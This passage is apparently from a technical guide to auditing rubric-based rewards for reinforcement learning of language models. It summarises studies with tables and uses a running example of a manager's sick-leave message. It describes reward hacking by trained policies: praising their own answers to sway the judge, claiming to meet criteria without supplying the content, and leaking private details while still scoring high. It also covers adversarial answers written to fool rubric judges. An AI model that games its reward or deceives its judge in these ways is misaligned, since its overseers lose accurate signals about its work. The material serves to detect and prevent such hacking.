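Without a privacy criterion, adding the diagnosis does not lower the reward. With a privacy criterion weighted at 2, adding it lowers the reward by less than deleting the handover does, so Answer A, which leaks the diagnosis, still scores higher than Answer B, which keeps it private. Because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, the developer has to judge a fall of 0.17 against the changes that other edits cause.

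With a real judge, the separate verdicts help locate a fault. If adding the diagnosis to the message changes no verdict, either the rubric has no criterion for it or the judge missed the leak. If the privacy verdict changes but a leaking message still outscores a private one, the privacy criterion's weight is too low. The developer should also try a leak that names no illness, such as a mention of the oncology ward. It is also useful to change the notes so that the employee has agreed to share the diagnosis. If adding it to the message still lowers the reward, the criterion is too strict.

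### What the reward paid for in 300 clinical cases

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran this test on an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows the average change in reward, in points out of 100, under the weighted sum, under the same criteria in groups whose criteria must all be met, and under ProRubric, which also rewrites the groups and adds failure clauses.

| Change to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
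|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Meet part of a criterion | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the score far more than paraphrasing did, with a confidence interval of 5.9 to 8.7 points. Adding a needless test (+0.3) or deleting the most important recommendation (−0.9) changed the score no more than paraphrasing did, so the reward showed no clear response to either. If the effects are additive, an answer that deletes that recommendation and names one more item gains about 6 points.

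Even ProRubric, which penalized the needless test, deducted only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice. In a list of 30 equally weighted criteria, each is worth only 3.3 points, and an answer that already failed the relevant criterion cannot lose those points. Testing altered answers also shows which faults remain after a repair. Adding the appropriateness criterion from the earlier training experiments changed the weighted sum's response to a needless test from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 4.6, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.5.

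The paper repeated part of the test in other fields. Here, "extra material" means correct, relevant content that nobody asked for. The last column shows again how appropriateness changed after training with the weighted sum.

| Field | Name an item | Add extra material | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |
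| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |

The test correctly identified medicine as the field most at risk. But it would have ranked science as the safest, and science had the second-largest fall. Writing improved even though its rubrics strongly rewarded extra material. Altered answers show which changes raise the reward, but the trained policy also depends on which of those changes are easy for the model to make and how well it makes them.

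### Breaking one criterion at a time

Qian and colleagues tested judges with more tightly controlled alterations. For each of 1,500 prompts from HealthBench and RubricBench, they revised a reference answer until it met every expert criterion. They then made the smallest edit that would make it fail one criterion, such as removing a required fact, omitting a safety warning or changing the conditions under which some advice applies. They rechecked every criterion and kept the 1,498 altered answers that failed only the target criterion.

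The judges had to mark that criterion, and no other, as broken. When they assessed each criterion separately, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 27 per cent of the answers and Llama 3.1 405B on 34 per cent. One wrong verdict on any other criterion also counted as a failure, so the judges may have caught more of the faults than these rates suggest. A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time on each of ten criteria would succeed on about 35 per cent of answers. Because verdicts on the untouched criteria can be wrong too, a developer shouldn't draw conclusions from a single altered answer. Showing the judges the broader headings each criterion belonged to raised their success rates to 31 and 37 per cent.

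To find criteria missing from the rubric, the developer should test faults taken from the independent table of requirements, because edits based on the rubric's own criteria can't expose them. For the row "keeps the diagnosis from the team", the developer would write an answer that reveals the diagnosis to the team, whether or not the rubric has a matching criterion.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mubric*, take their faults from real answers. A model compared the better and worse answers in 1,000 pairs and extracted 201 reusable kinds of defect. For a new task, one model writes a reference answer, and others add relevant defects one at a time and confirm that each makes the answer worse. The rubric detects a defect if

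$$\Delta S\ge\delta_{\text{total}}\quad\text{or}\quad \max_j \Delta s_j\ge\delta_{\text{item}}$$

where $\Delta S$ is the fall in the total score, $\Delta s_j$ is the fall on criterion $j$, and the two $\delta$ values are thresholds. If the rubric seems to miss a defect, the judge scores the answers three more times and the majority result counts. A model then clarifies, reweights or adds a criterion, and the new version replaces the old one only if it penalises the same defects better. On 703 pairs with known preferences, the resulting rubrics chose the preferred answer 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for the best of six other methods.

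The second condition is too lenient for a training reward. With a privacy weight of 2, adding the diagnosis lowers the privacy criterion from full marks to zero. This counts as detection even though Answer A still beats Answer B. A developer should also check that the altered answer's total score falls below that of an acceptable but incomplete answer. Yang and colleagues left safety tasks out of their evaluation because the right answer may depend on a policy that the prompt doesn't state. A developer who has such a policy can write safety defects directly from it.

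### Answers written to fool the judge

To produce an adversarial answer, a model reads a criterion and tries to score well on it while defeating its purpose. Such answers are closer to what reinforcement learning might find than ordinary altered answers, which contain faults that someone thought to insert. Yu and colleagues test their judge for image questions with fluent answers that avoid the question, go off topic or are confidently wrong.

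In *PReMISE*, released in May 2026, Roy and colleagues include adversarial answers in a broader audit of general rubrics. The audit has four axes:

- **Structural adequacy** is the average number of properties, out of the five described earlier for a usable criterion, that each criterion has.
- **Reliability** covers agreement between three judges (Krippendorff's alpha), how often one judge changes its verdict when it repeats the task, and whether rewording a criterion changes the scores.
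- **Preference fit** covers how often a judge using the rubric picks the answer people preferred, how many of the criteria apply to a typical prompt, and how many distinct qualities they measure.
- **Adversarial robustness** is how well the rubric withstands answers written to exploit it.

The measure of robustness is the verified fool rate. An attacker model writes $N$ answers aimed at a criterion, the judge scores them from 0 to 10, and a separate verifier, which doesn't see the judge's scores, decides whether the high-scoring ones violate the criterion's purpose:

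$$\text{VFR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[s_i\ge\tau]\,e_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the judge's score, $\tau$ is the threshold for a high score, and $e_i$ is 1 if the verifier finds a violation and 0 otherwise. Roy and colleagues used 500 attacks per criterion and a threshold of 7. If 300 attacks score at least 7 and the verifier finds violations in 232 of them, the fool rate is 232/500, or 46.4 per cent.

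*PReMISE* compared six sources of rubrics on four preference datasets. Five were existing methods. AgentEval writes criteria from a description of the task, and the other four derive them from preferences. The sixth source was the paper's own procedure. The table shows the main results first, then the results for repaired versions of the *PReMISE* rubrics.

| Rubric source | Structure (of 5) | Alpha | Changed verdicts (%) | Fool rate (%) | Preference accuracy (%) |
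|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | .558 | 37.8 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | .319 | 13.9 | 29.7 | 68.7 |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | .513 | 25.9 | 50.2 | 68.2 |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | .358 | 34.6 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | .582 | 28.1 | 33.0 | 68.2 |
| PReMISE | 4.21 | .531 | 26.3 | 46.4 | 65.0 |
| PReMISE, fool-rate repair | 4.39 | .519 | 27.4 | 36.0 | 64.9 |
| PReMISE, preference repair | 3.83 | .499 | 24.1 | 43.2 | 68.6 |

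No rubric source is best on every measure. Inverse CAI has the second-highest agreement between judges but also the highest fool rate, so judges can agree closely on a rubric that is easy to exploit. Auto-Rubric has the lowest fool rate and the highest preference accuracy, but its judges agree least. On one dataset, its criteria applied to only 3 per cent of prompts, which leaves an attacker little to exploit but also leaves most answers unchecked.

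### Repairing what the audit finds

To lower the fool rate, a model edits each criterion using examples of the judge's mistakes. The seven available kinds of edit include stating when the criterion applies, ruling out credit for a superficial feature, and capping the score if the answer has a serious fault. The procedure keeps an edit only if it lowers the fool rate on separate test data without reducing reliability too much. This cut the average fool rate from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent, while reliability (alpha) fell from .531 to .519. When the procedure ignored reliability losses, the fool rate fell to 29.9 per cent and alpha to .488.

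The preference repair drops a criterion if the preferred answer doesn't score higher on it often enough. A length criterion, for example, may distinguish many pairs of answers without predicting which one people prefer. This repair raised preference accuracy from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent. The version with the lower fool rate still had an accuracy of 64.9 per cent, so the two headline gains come from different rubrics.

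The accuracy gain is also less impressive than it looks, because the repair mostly undid the harm that the original rubric had caused. Roy and colleagues tested three judges with two prompt formats each. In one of these six settings, a judge often refused to answer when it had no rubric. In the other five, average accuracy was 68.7 per cent without a rubric and 68.5 per cent with the repaired one.

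The fool rates are approximate too. Three people checked 42 high-scoring answers, and the verifier caught 16 of the 19 they considered exploits but also flagged 6 sound answers. False alarms inflate the rate, and a stronger attacker could find exploits that this one missed. Even at the lower rate, 36 per cent of deliberate attacks still worked. Roy and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of these rubrics, so nobody knows how much the lower rate would reduce reward hacking.

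Neither repair checks for missing requirements. A successful attack on the criterion "says who takes over the work" is a message that seems to explain the handover but doesn't, so a message that explains it properly but reveals the diagnosis wouldn't count as an attack. The preference repair could even remove a privacy criterion if the people who ranked the answers hadn't noticed the leaks. Roy and colleagues say their method isn't intended for safety rules that should override preferences, so a developer should keep such rules out of the preference repair.

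### Picking the best of many answers

Another check lets the starting model supply the faults. The developer samples $N$ answers to a prompt and selects the one with the highest reward:

$$y^*=\arg\max_{i\le N} R(x,y_i)$$

In best-of-$N$ sampling, the model generates $N$ answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Like training, this favours answers that score well, but it leaves the model unchanged. The developer then checks whether the held-out qualities of the selected answers improve or decline as $N$ grows.

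In the earlier example, half of the messages explain the handover. Of those that do, 20 per cent keep the diagnosis private, compared with 80 per cent of the rest. Under the manager's original rubric, the selected message explains the handover unless none of the $N$ samples does, so the share of selected messages that keep the diagnosis private is $0.2+0.6\times0.5^N$.

| Messages sampled | Average reward of the selected message | Share that keep the diagnosis private |
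|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 24% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 20% |

The warning sign is that the reward improves while privacy gets worse. Several messages will often tie for first place, and the developer should choose among them at random.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which performance first rises and then falls as $N$, the number of answers sampled, increases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that selecting the top answer can make reward hacking worse when the reward is faulty. This is a drawback in a finished product, but in an audit it helps expose the reward's faults. A stronger judge should also regrade the selected answers, because selection favours those that the training judge overrates.

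How well this check predicts training results is less clear, and the available evidence comes from reward models, not rubrics. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its test strongly predicted best-of-$N$ results, but results after reinforcement learning also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that tests on fixed pairs, such as the original RewardBench, had weak or no correlation with best-of-$N$ scores. Best-of-$N$ is also a limited guide to training because it can select only answers that the starting model already writes, while training can make a very rare kind of answer common.

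### Short pilot runs

A pilot run trains the policy for a small part of the planned run, using the real judge and reward, and regularly scores its answers on held-out criteria. In the repeated medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 32 points over 300 steps, and 20 of those points were lost by step 50. A 50-step pilot would have revealed most of the drop if it had measured appropriateness as well as the reward.

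Other faults take longer to appear. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave judges deliberate biases, such as favouring answers that praise themselves. Policies began to exploit these biases at widely different steps, and in two settings they never did so during the run. The paper suggests that the behaviour was rare in those settings and that the policy might have needed many more steps to discover it.

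In a comparison run that Wang and colleagues report in *OPD Before RL*, the policy increasingly claimed to meet the rubric without supplying the required content. By step 600, a phrase search for such claims flagged 75.2 per cent of its answers. When the same judge regraded the answers with instructions to give these claims no credit, the overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A short pilot might have missed this, but regrading with stricter instructions takes little enough effort to include in any pilot.

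A short pilot run can look successful if it stops before the score falls. In a run by Rao and Callison-Burch, the score on validation prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45, so a pilot that ended at step 25 would not have shown the decline.

A pilot on a smaller policy takes less compute, but the smaller policy may fail differently from the large one, as the small and large models did in the unlearning experiments. A developer who wants to know how a large policy will behave should run at least the final pilot on that policy.

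Simulations that use stored answers can't fully replace a pilot. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compared such a simulation with real training runs. The simulation helped rule out set-ups that could barely learn, but its measurements didn't predict how often the trained models would write correct code.

### An order of checks

The table lists the checks in a practical order, mostly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. The resource estimates are illustrative and assume 100 sick-leave prompts that share one rubric of four criteria. Comparing requirements with criteria takes specialists' time, but it comes early because it identifies the faults to put in the altered answers.

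| Check | Approximate cost | Fault it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Check each criterion for the five properties | A few model calls per criterion | Vague, compound or contradictory wording |
| Compare requirements with criteria | Hours of specialists' time | A missing requirement |
| Calculate rewards for invented answers | Minutes, with no judge | A serious failure that other criteria can offset |
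| Score altered answers, with a paraphrase as control | 2,400 verdicts for six versions of each answer | An edit that the reward ignores or moves the wrong way |
| Score adversarial answers | 2,000 attacks to write and score, plus verification | Wording that an answer can satisfy without serving its purpose |
| Select the best of 64 answers | 25,600 verdicts | An omitted quality that declines as the reward rises |
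| Compare the judge with experts | Days of experts' time | Criteria that the judge misapplies |
| Run a 50-step pilot | About 100,000 verdicts, plus training | Faults that appear as the policy changes |

The pilot's cost estimate assumes 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. Experts should label some of the answers that won best-of-64 selection, because the judge is most likely to have overrated those. After any repair, the developer should repeat the cheaper checks before moving on. A new criterion changes every other criterion's share of the total weight, and a clause that closes one loophole can make the wording harder for the judge to apply.

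## Faults that appear only during training

Every check so far uses answers that someone wrote or a model had already sampled. Training changes the policy, which can then write answers that no auditor has seen. Suppose the manager's rubric, which includes the criterion that the message "names no illness, symptom or treatment of the employee", has passed all its tests. Once in 100,000 messages, the starting model adds a line such as "I've attached my notes for whoever takes over." The message meets the criterion even though the attached notes name an illness. Selecting the best of 64 answers to each of 100 prompts involves 6,400 messages, so that check has about a 6 per cent chance of finding such a line.

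A training run samples many more messages, so the line will probably appear eventually. If the judge accepts the attachment as an explanation of the handover, and the other 15 messages in the group fail that criterion but otherwise score the same, the message with the line gets an advantage of about +3.9, the highest possible in a group of 16. The line then becomes more likely in later groups.

Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies learned to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant". This often convinced the judge that the advice was relevant.

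### What to watch

A developer can track four things at regular checkpoints, and each can miss something.

| Measurement | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out criteria | Scores fall while the reward rises | A fault that no held-out criterion covers |
| Comparison without the rubric | Judges begin to prefer the starting model | A rare fault, such as one leak in 500 messages |
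| Answer length | Answers keep growing after quality stops improving | A fault that takes few words, such as the attachment |
| Reference judge using the same rubric | Its score stalls while the training judge's score rises | A requirement missing from the rubric |

None of these is sure to catch the attachment, so someone should also read some of the highest-scoring answers at each checkpoint.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a warning sign in *Rubric Dropout*, where the training judge's scores kept rising after a second judge's scores began to fall. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the model's answers on the hard part of HealthBench. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from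 GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 per cent. In a similar science run, the score from Sonnet fell about 22 points from its peak, and late in training every answer ran to the length limit.

A gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence of a fault, because one judge may simply be stricter. A stronger warning is one score falling during training while the other rises, since a constant bias can't cause that. A bias that grows as the answers change could, however, so people should check some of the disputed verdicts.

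### The self-internalization gap

Strong reference judges are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge, because it uses only the probabilities that the policy assigns to text. It has four steps:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in view.
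3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answer.
4. Subtract the figure from step 2 from the figure in step 3, and average over all the answers.

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(\ell^{\text{without}}_{ij}-\ell^{\text{with}}_{ij}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of answers per prompt, and each $\ell$ is an average log-probability per token. The gap $\Delta$ is normally negative because the policy wrote these answers with the rubric in its context. If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is about 26 per cent less probable without the rubric. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the answers it would write with the rubric even when the rubric is absent.

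Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference reward, which is calculated from the reference panel's verdicts. The gap kept closing until the end under the strong training judge, but under the weak one it came closest to zero partway through, then levelled off or widened. A developer can therefore stop training once the gap has not moved closer to zero for several checkpoints, and keep the checkpoint where it was closest. In every run, that checkpoint was within 100 steps of the one with the highest reference reward. The training judge's reward can't be used to decide when to stop in this way, because it peaked at or near the end of every run.

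The match between the peaks is better evidence than the correlations, since any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. Mahmoud and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations. The panel's scores for the answers written with the rubric stayed stable, so the gap didn't close because those answers got worse. Length can't explain the pattern either, because answers grew most under the weak judge (4.1 times as long in medicine, against 2.8 under the strong one), where the gap stopped closing.

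Stopping helped only slightly, though. In medical runs with the weak judge and policies of three sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 per cent of reference reward, while choosing it by training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 per cent.

The gap also can't show that the rubric is missing a requirement. If the rubric has no privacy criterion, the answers written with the rubric in view may reveal the diagnosis too, and the gap closes as the policy learns to imitate them. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, but the panel preferred the starting model when judging without the rubric.

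### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, so it is hard to tell whether a monitor noticed it in time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with CHERRL, a training environment whose judge has a known bias:

$$R=R_{\text{clean}}+\alpha b$$

A normal judge supplies $R_{\text{clean}}$. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main runs, $\alpha$ is 0.5. The four-billion-parameter policy is trained on the total reward, while the researchers track the two parts separately. They count hacking as starting at the step when both the bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature pass set thresholds. Six of the eight runs reached that point.

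| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps and is below 1 when the feature is less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Within each set of prompts, a lower ratio went with a later onset. This fits the covariance account of omitted qualities, in which training spreads whatever tends to appear in high-scoring answers. Six runs is a small sample, but a developer could calculate the ratio for a suspected shortcut early in a run. A low ratio is no reason to stop monitoring, since self-praise took over after more than 450 steps.

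The damage showed up on HealthBench but not on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark. Training on health prompts with the self-praise bonus lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training on the clean reward raised it to 47.4. Among the models trained on instructions, the one that learned self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, and the one trained on the clean reward scored 8.5.

The researchers also built an agent that reads the training log, compares early and late answers, and searches for the step when a shortcut took hold. It is given the total reward but not its two parts. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began differed from the reference by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step on its own, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Since all six runs contained hacking, these results don't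 show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features were also easier to notice than a rare leak would be. A developer could plant a similar bias in a pilot run to test whether the planned monitoring detects it.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

A fixed rubric can reward the same shortcut at every training step. Rubric Dropout makes the reward less predictable by removing a random fraction of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

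Yang and colleagues tested this on models of three sizes. The table gives Sonnet's average percentage score between steps 400 and 600 on benchmarks that weren't in the training data.

| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science, no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
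| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria lowered the largest model's medical score to 27.7, perhaps because the rest covered too little of what makes an answer good.

The medical gains are less certain than they appear in the table. The largest, from 23.2 to 26.2, came from a setting that the team ran twice, and the second run scored 23.1. The other dropout results in the table come from single runs. The largest model's gains of 6 to 7 points in science are harder to attribute to chance.

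Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. The largest model's best medical score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped, so a developer who can recognise the peak and stop training there gains little from dropout.

### What dropout does to a lone safety criterion

Suppose the manager's rubric gives privacy a weight of 4, and a group has two answers like A, which leaks the diagnosis, and two like B, which omits the handover. Under the full rubric, each A has an advantage of −1. Each step must keep at least three of the four criteria, so it can drop only one. In a quarter of the steps it drops privacy, and A's advantage becomes +1. A's average advantage is then −0.5, which halves the pressure against the leak.

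A longer rubric can weaken it much more. Suppose the handover's 3 points are split among three criteria worth 1 point each, and every criterion has an independent 50 per cent chance of being dropped at each step. The privacy criterion is kept in half the steps, and B wins all of them. In another 44 per cent of steps, the privacy criterion is dropped but at least one handover criterion remains, so A wins. GRPO rescales each group's rewards, so a 1-point win gives the same advantage as a 4-point win. A's average advantage is therefore only −0.06.

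An ideal message, which explains the handover without leaking, never scores below either answer, so training can still favour it if the policy writes one. But dropout works by making the policy rely less on any single criterion. Before GRPO's rescaling, the variance it adds to an answer's advantage through criterion $k$ is

$$f(1-f)\,w_k^2\,d_k^2$$

where $f$ is the fraction dropped, $w_k$ is the weight and $d_k$ is the answer's verdict minus the group's average verdict. The noise is therefore greatest when one heavily weighted criterion separates the answers, as a privacy criterion should.

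Yang and colleagues mention giving each criterion its own dropout rate, with a rate of zero for any that must always count, but they didn't test this. Safety, privacy and fairness criteria should have a rate of zero. Stating the privacy requirement in three differently worded criteria would also help, since all three would be missing in only one step in eight. However, this wouldn't work with Block Dropout, a variant that removes similarly worded criteria together so that a near-copy can't keep rewarding the same shortcut.

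### Rubrics revised during training

Dropout can't penalise a fault that the rubric never mentions. Some methods therefore add criteria as the policy changes.

Rezaei and colleagues base new criteria on differences between answers. At each step, a model compares eight of the current policy's answers to a prompt with eight from an earlier version of the policy. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into about eight new criteria. The justification is a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect an update:

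$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\in\text{missing}}|w_k|$$

The left side is the distance between the update that all the true criteria would produce and the update that the rubric produces. On the right, the square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters, and the sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a true criterion lowers the upper limit on this distance, but may not reduce the distance itself. Results improved by up to 8 per cent over training on the original human-written rubrics alone.

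In *DR Tulu*, a model reads all the policy's answers to a prompt, along with the search results behind them. It adds criteria for strengths that the rubric doesn't yet reward and for common faults, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. The whole reinforcement-learning stage, not the revisions alone, raised scores on four benchmarks by 6.4 to 16.0 points over the fine-tuned model.

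*AMARIS* also keeps a record of past answers and revisions. It adds or changes criteria when it detects a recurring fault or when the policy meets the current standard too easily. It beat the strongest competing methods by 2.8 points on GPQA-Diamond and 3.0 on HealthBench.

In *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), frozen copies of the starting model write and apply the criteria instead of an outside judge. The policy trains on a benchmark's own prompts without access to the benchmark's answers or rubrics. This raised HealthBench scores by up to 20.6 points.

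### Why each revision needs a fresh audit

A revision can introduce the kind of fault that the original audit was meant to catch. If the current and earlier policies both leak the diagnosis, comparing them reveals no difference and produces no privacy criterion. If only the current policy attaches the manager's notes, the model might treat this as a strength and add a criterion for "gives colleagues full background". Rezaei and colleagues tell the model to look for differences that separate helpful answers from attempts to game the reward, but it can still misjudge a difference.

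Revisions can also delete safety criteria. *DR Tulu* discards any added criterion on which all the current answers get the same score. This can remove a privacy criterion that no current answer violates, as can the filters that some developers use before training. The criteria written before training are kept throughout, so safety requirements belong among them.

In *SERPO*, Wang and colleagues rate each criterion by multiplying its variance across stored answers by its agreement with those answers' ranking as good, normal or bad. They delete any criterion that stays among the lowest-rated for three rounds. This could remove a correct privacy criterion if every stored answer meets it, because its variance is then zero, or if the "good" answers leak the diagnosis and the "bad" ones don't, because its agreement is then zero.

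In three *AMARIS* runs, the average number of safety criteria fell from 4.00 in the first 80 steps to 2.20 in the last 80, while criteria for optional extras rose from 1.05 to 6.55. The policy may have needed fewer safety criteria by then, but a developer can't tell from the counts and needs held-out safety tests to check.

These runs averaged 2.9 edits per update, or about 1,160 edits over 400 steps, too many for a person to review one by one. A program can repeat the basic checks after each revision by scoring a stored set of altered answers. It should reject the revision if, for example, a message that leaks the diagnosis now outscores one that keeps it private but omits the handover. The developer can also revise the rubric less often. Updating every eight steps instead of every step lowered the GPQA-Diamond score only from 41.1 to 40.9 and the HealthBench score from 35.6 to 35.3. Monitoring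 still needs a fixed rubric, because rewards from different versions aren't comparable.

### Fixed or changing rubrics

A fixed rubric is easier to audit, and people outside the company can see exactly what the training rewarded. *AMARIS* also provides evidence that a rubric can be effective without changing during the run. The researchers trained the same model with four versions of a general rubric.

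| Rubric | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version, fixed | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| Revised without the record of past steps | 39.1 | 33.9 |
| Final version from an earlier run, fixed from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 |
| Revised with the record | 41.2 | 35.5 |

Nearly all the improvement came from having better criteria, and little from changing them during the run.

Those better criteria existed only because an earlier run had exposed the initial version's faults, which is the argument for changing rubrics during training. A different model may also find shortcuts that the final version doesn't cover. If there is enough computing power for two runs, it is probably best to let the rubric change in the first, then audit the final version and keep it fixed in the second. With only one run, the developer can keep the safety, privacy and fairness criteria fixed and let the others change.

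In the manager's case, the first run might reveal that the model attaches the notes. The developer could then add the criterion "shares no document that contains confidential details about the employee". The second run should start from the original model, because the first run's policy may attach the notes to almost every message, and the new criterion would then have little effect.
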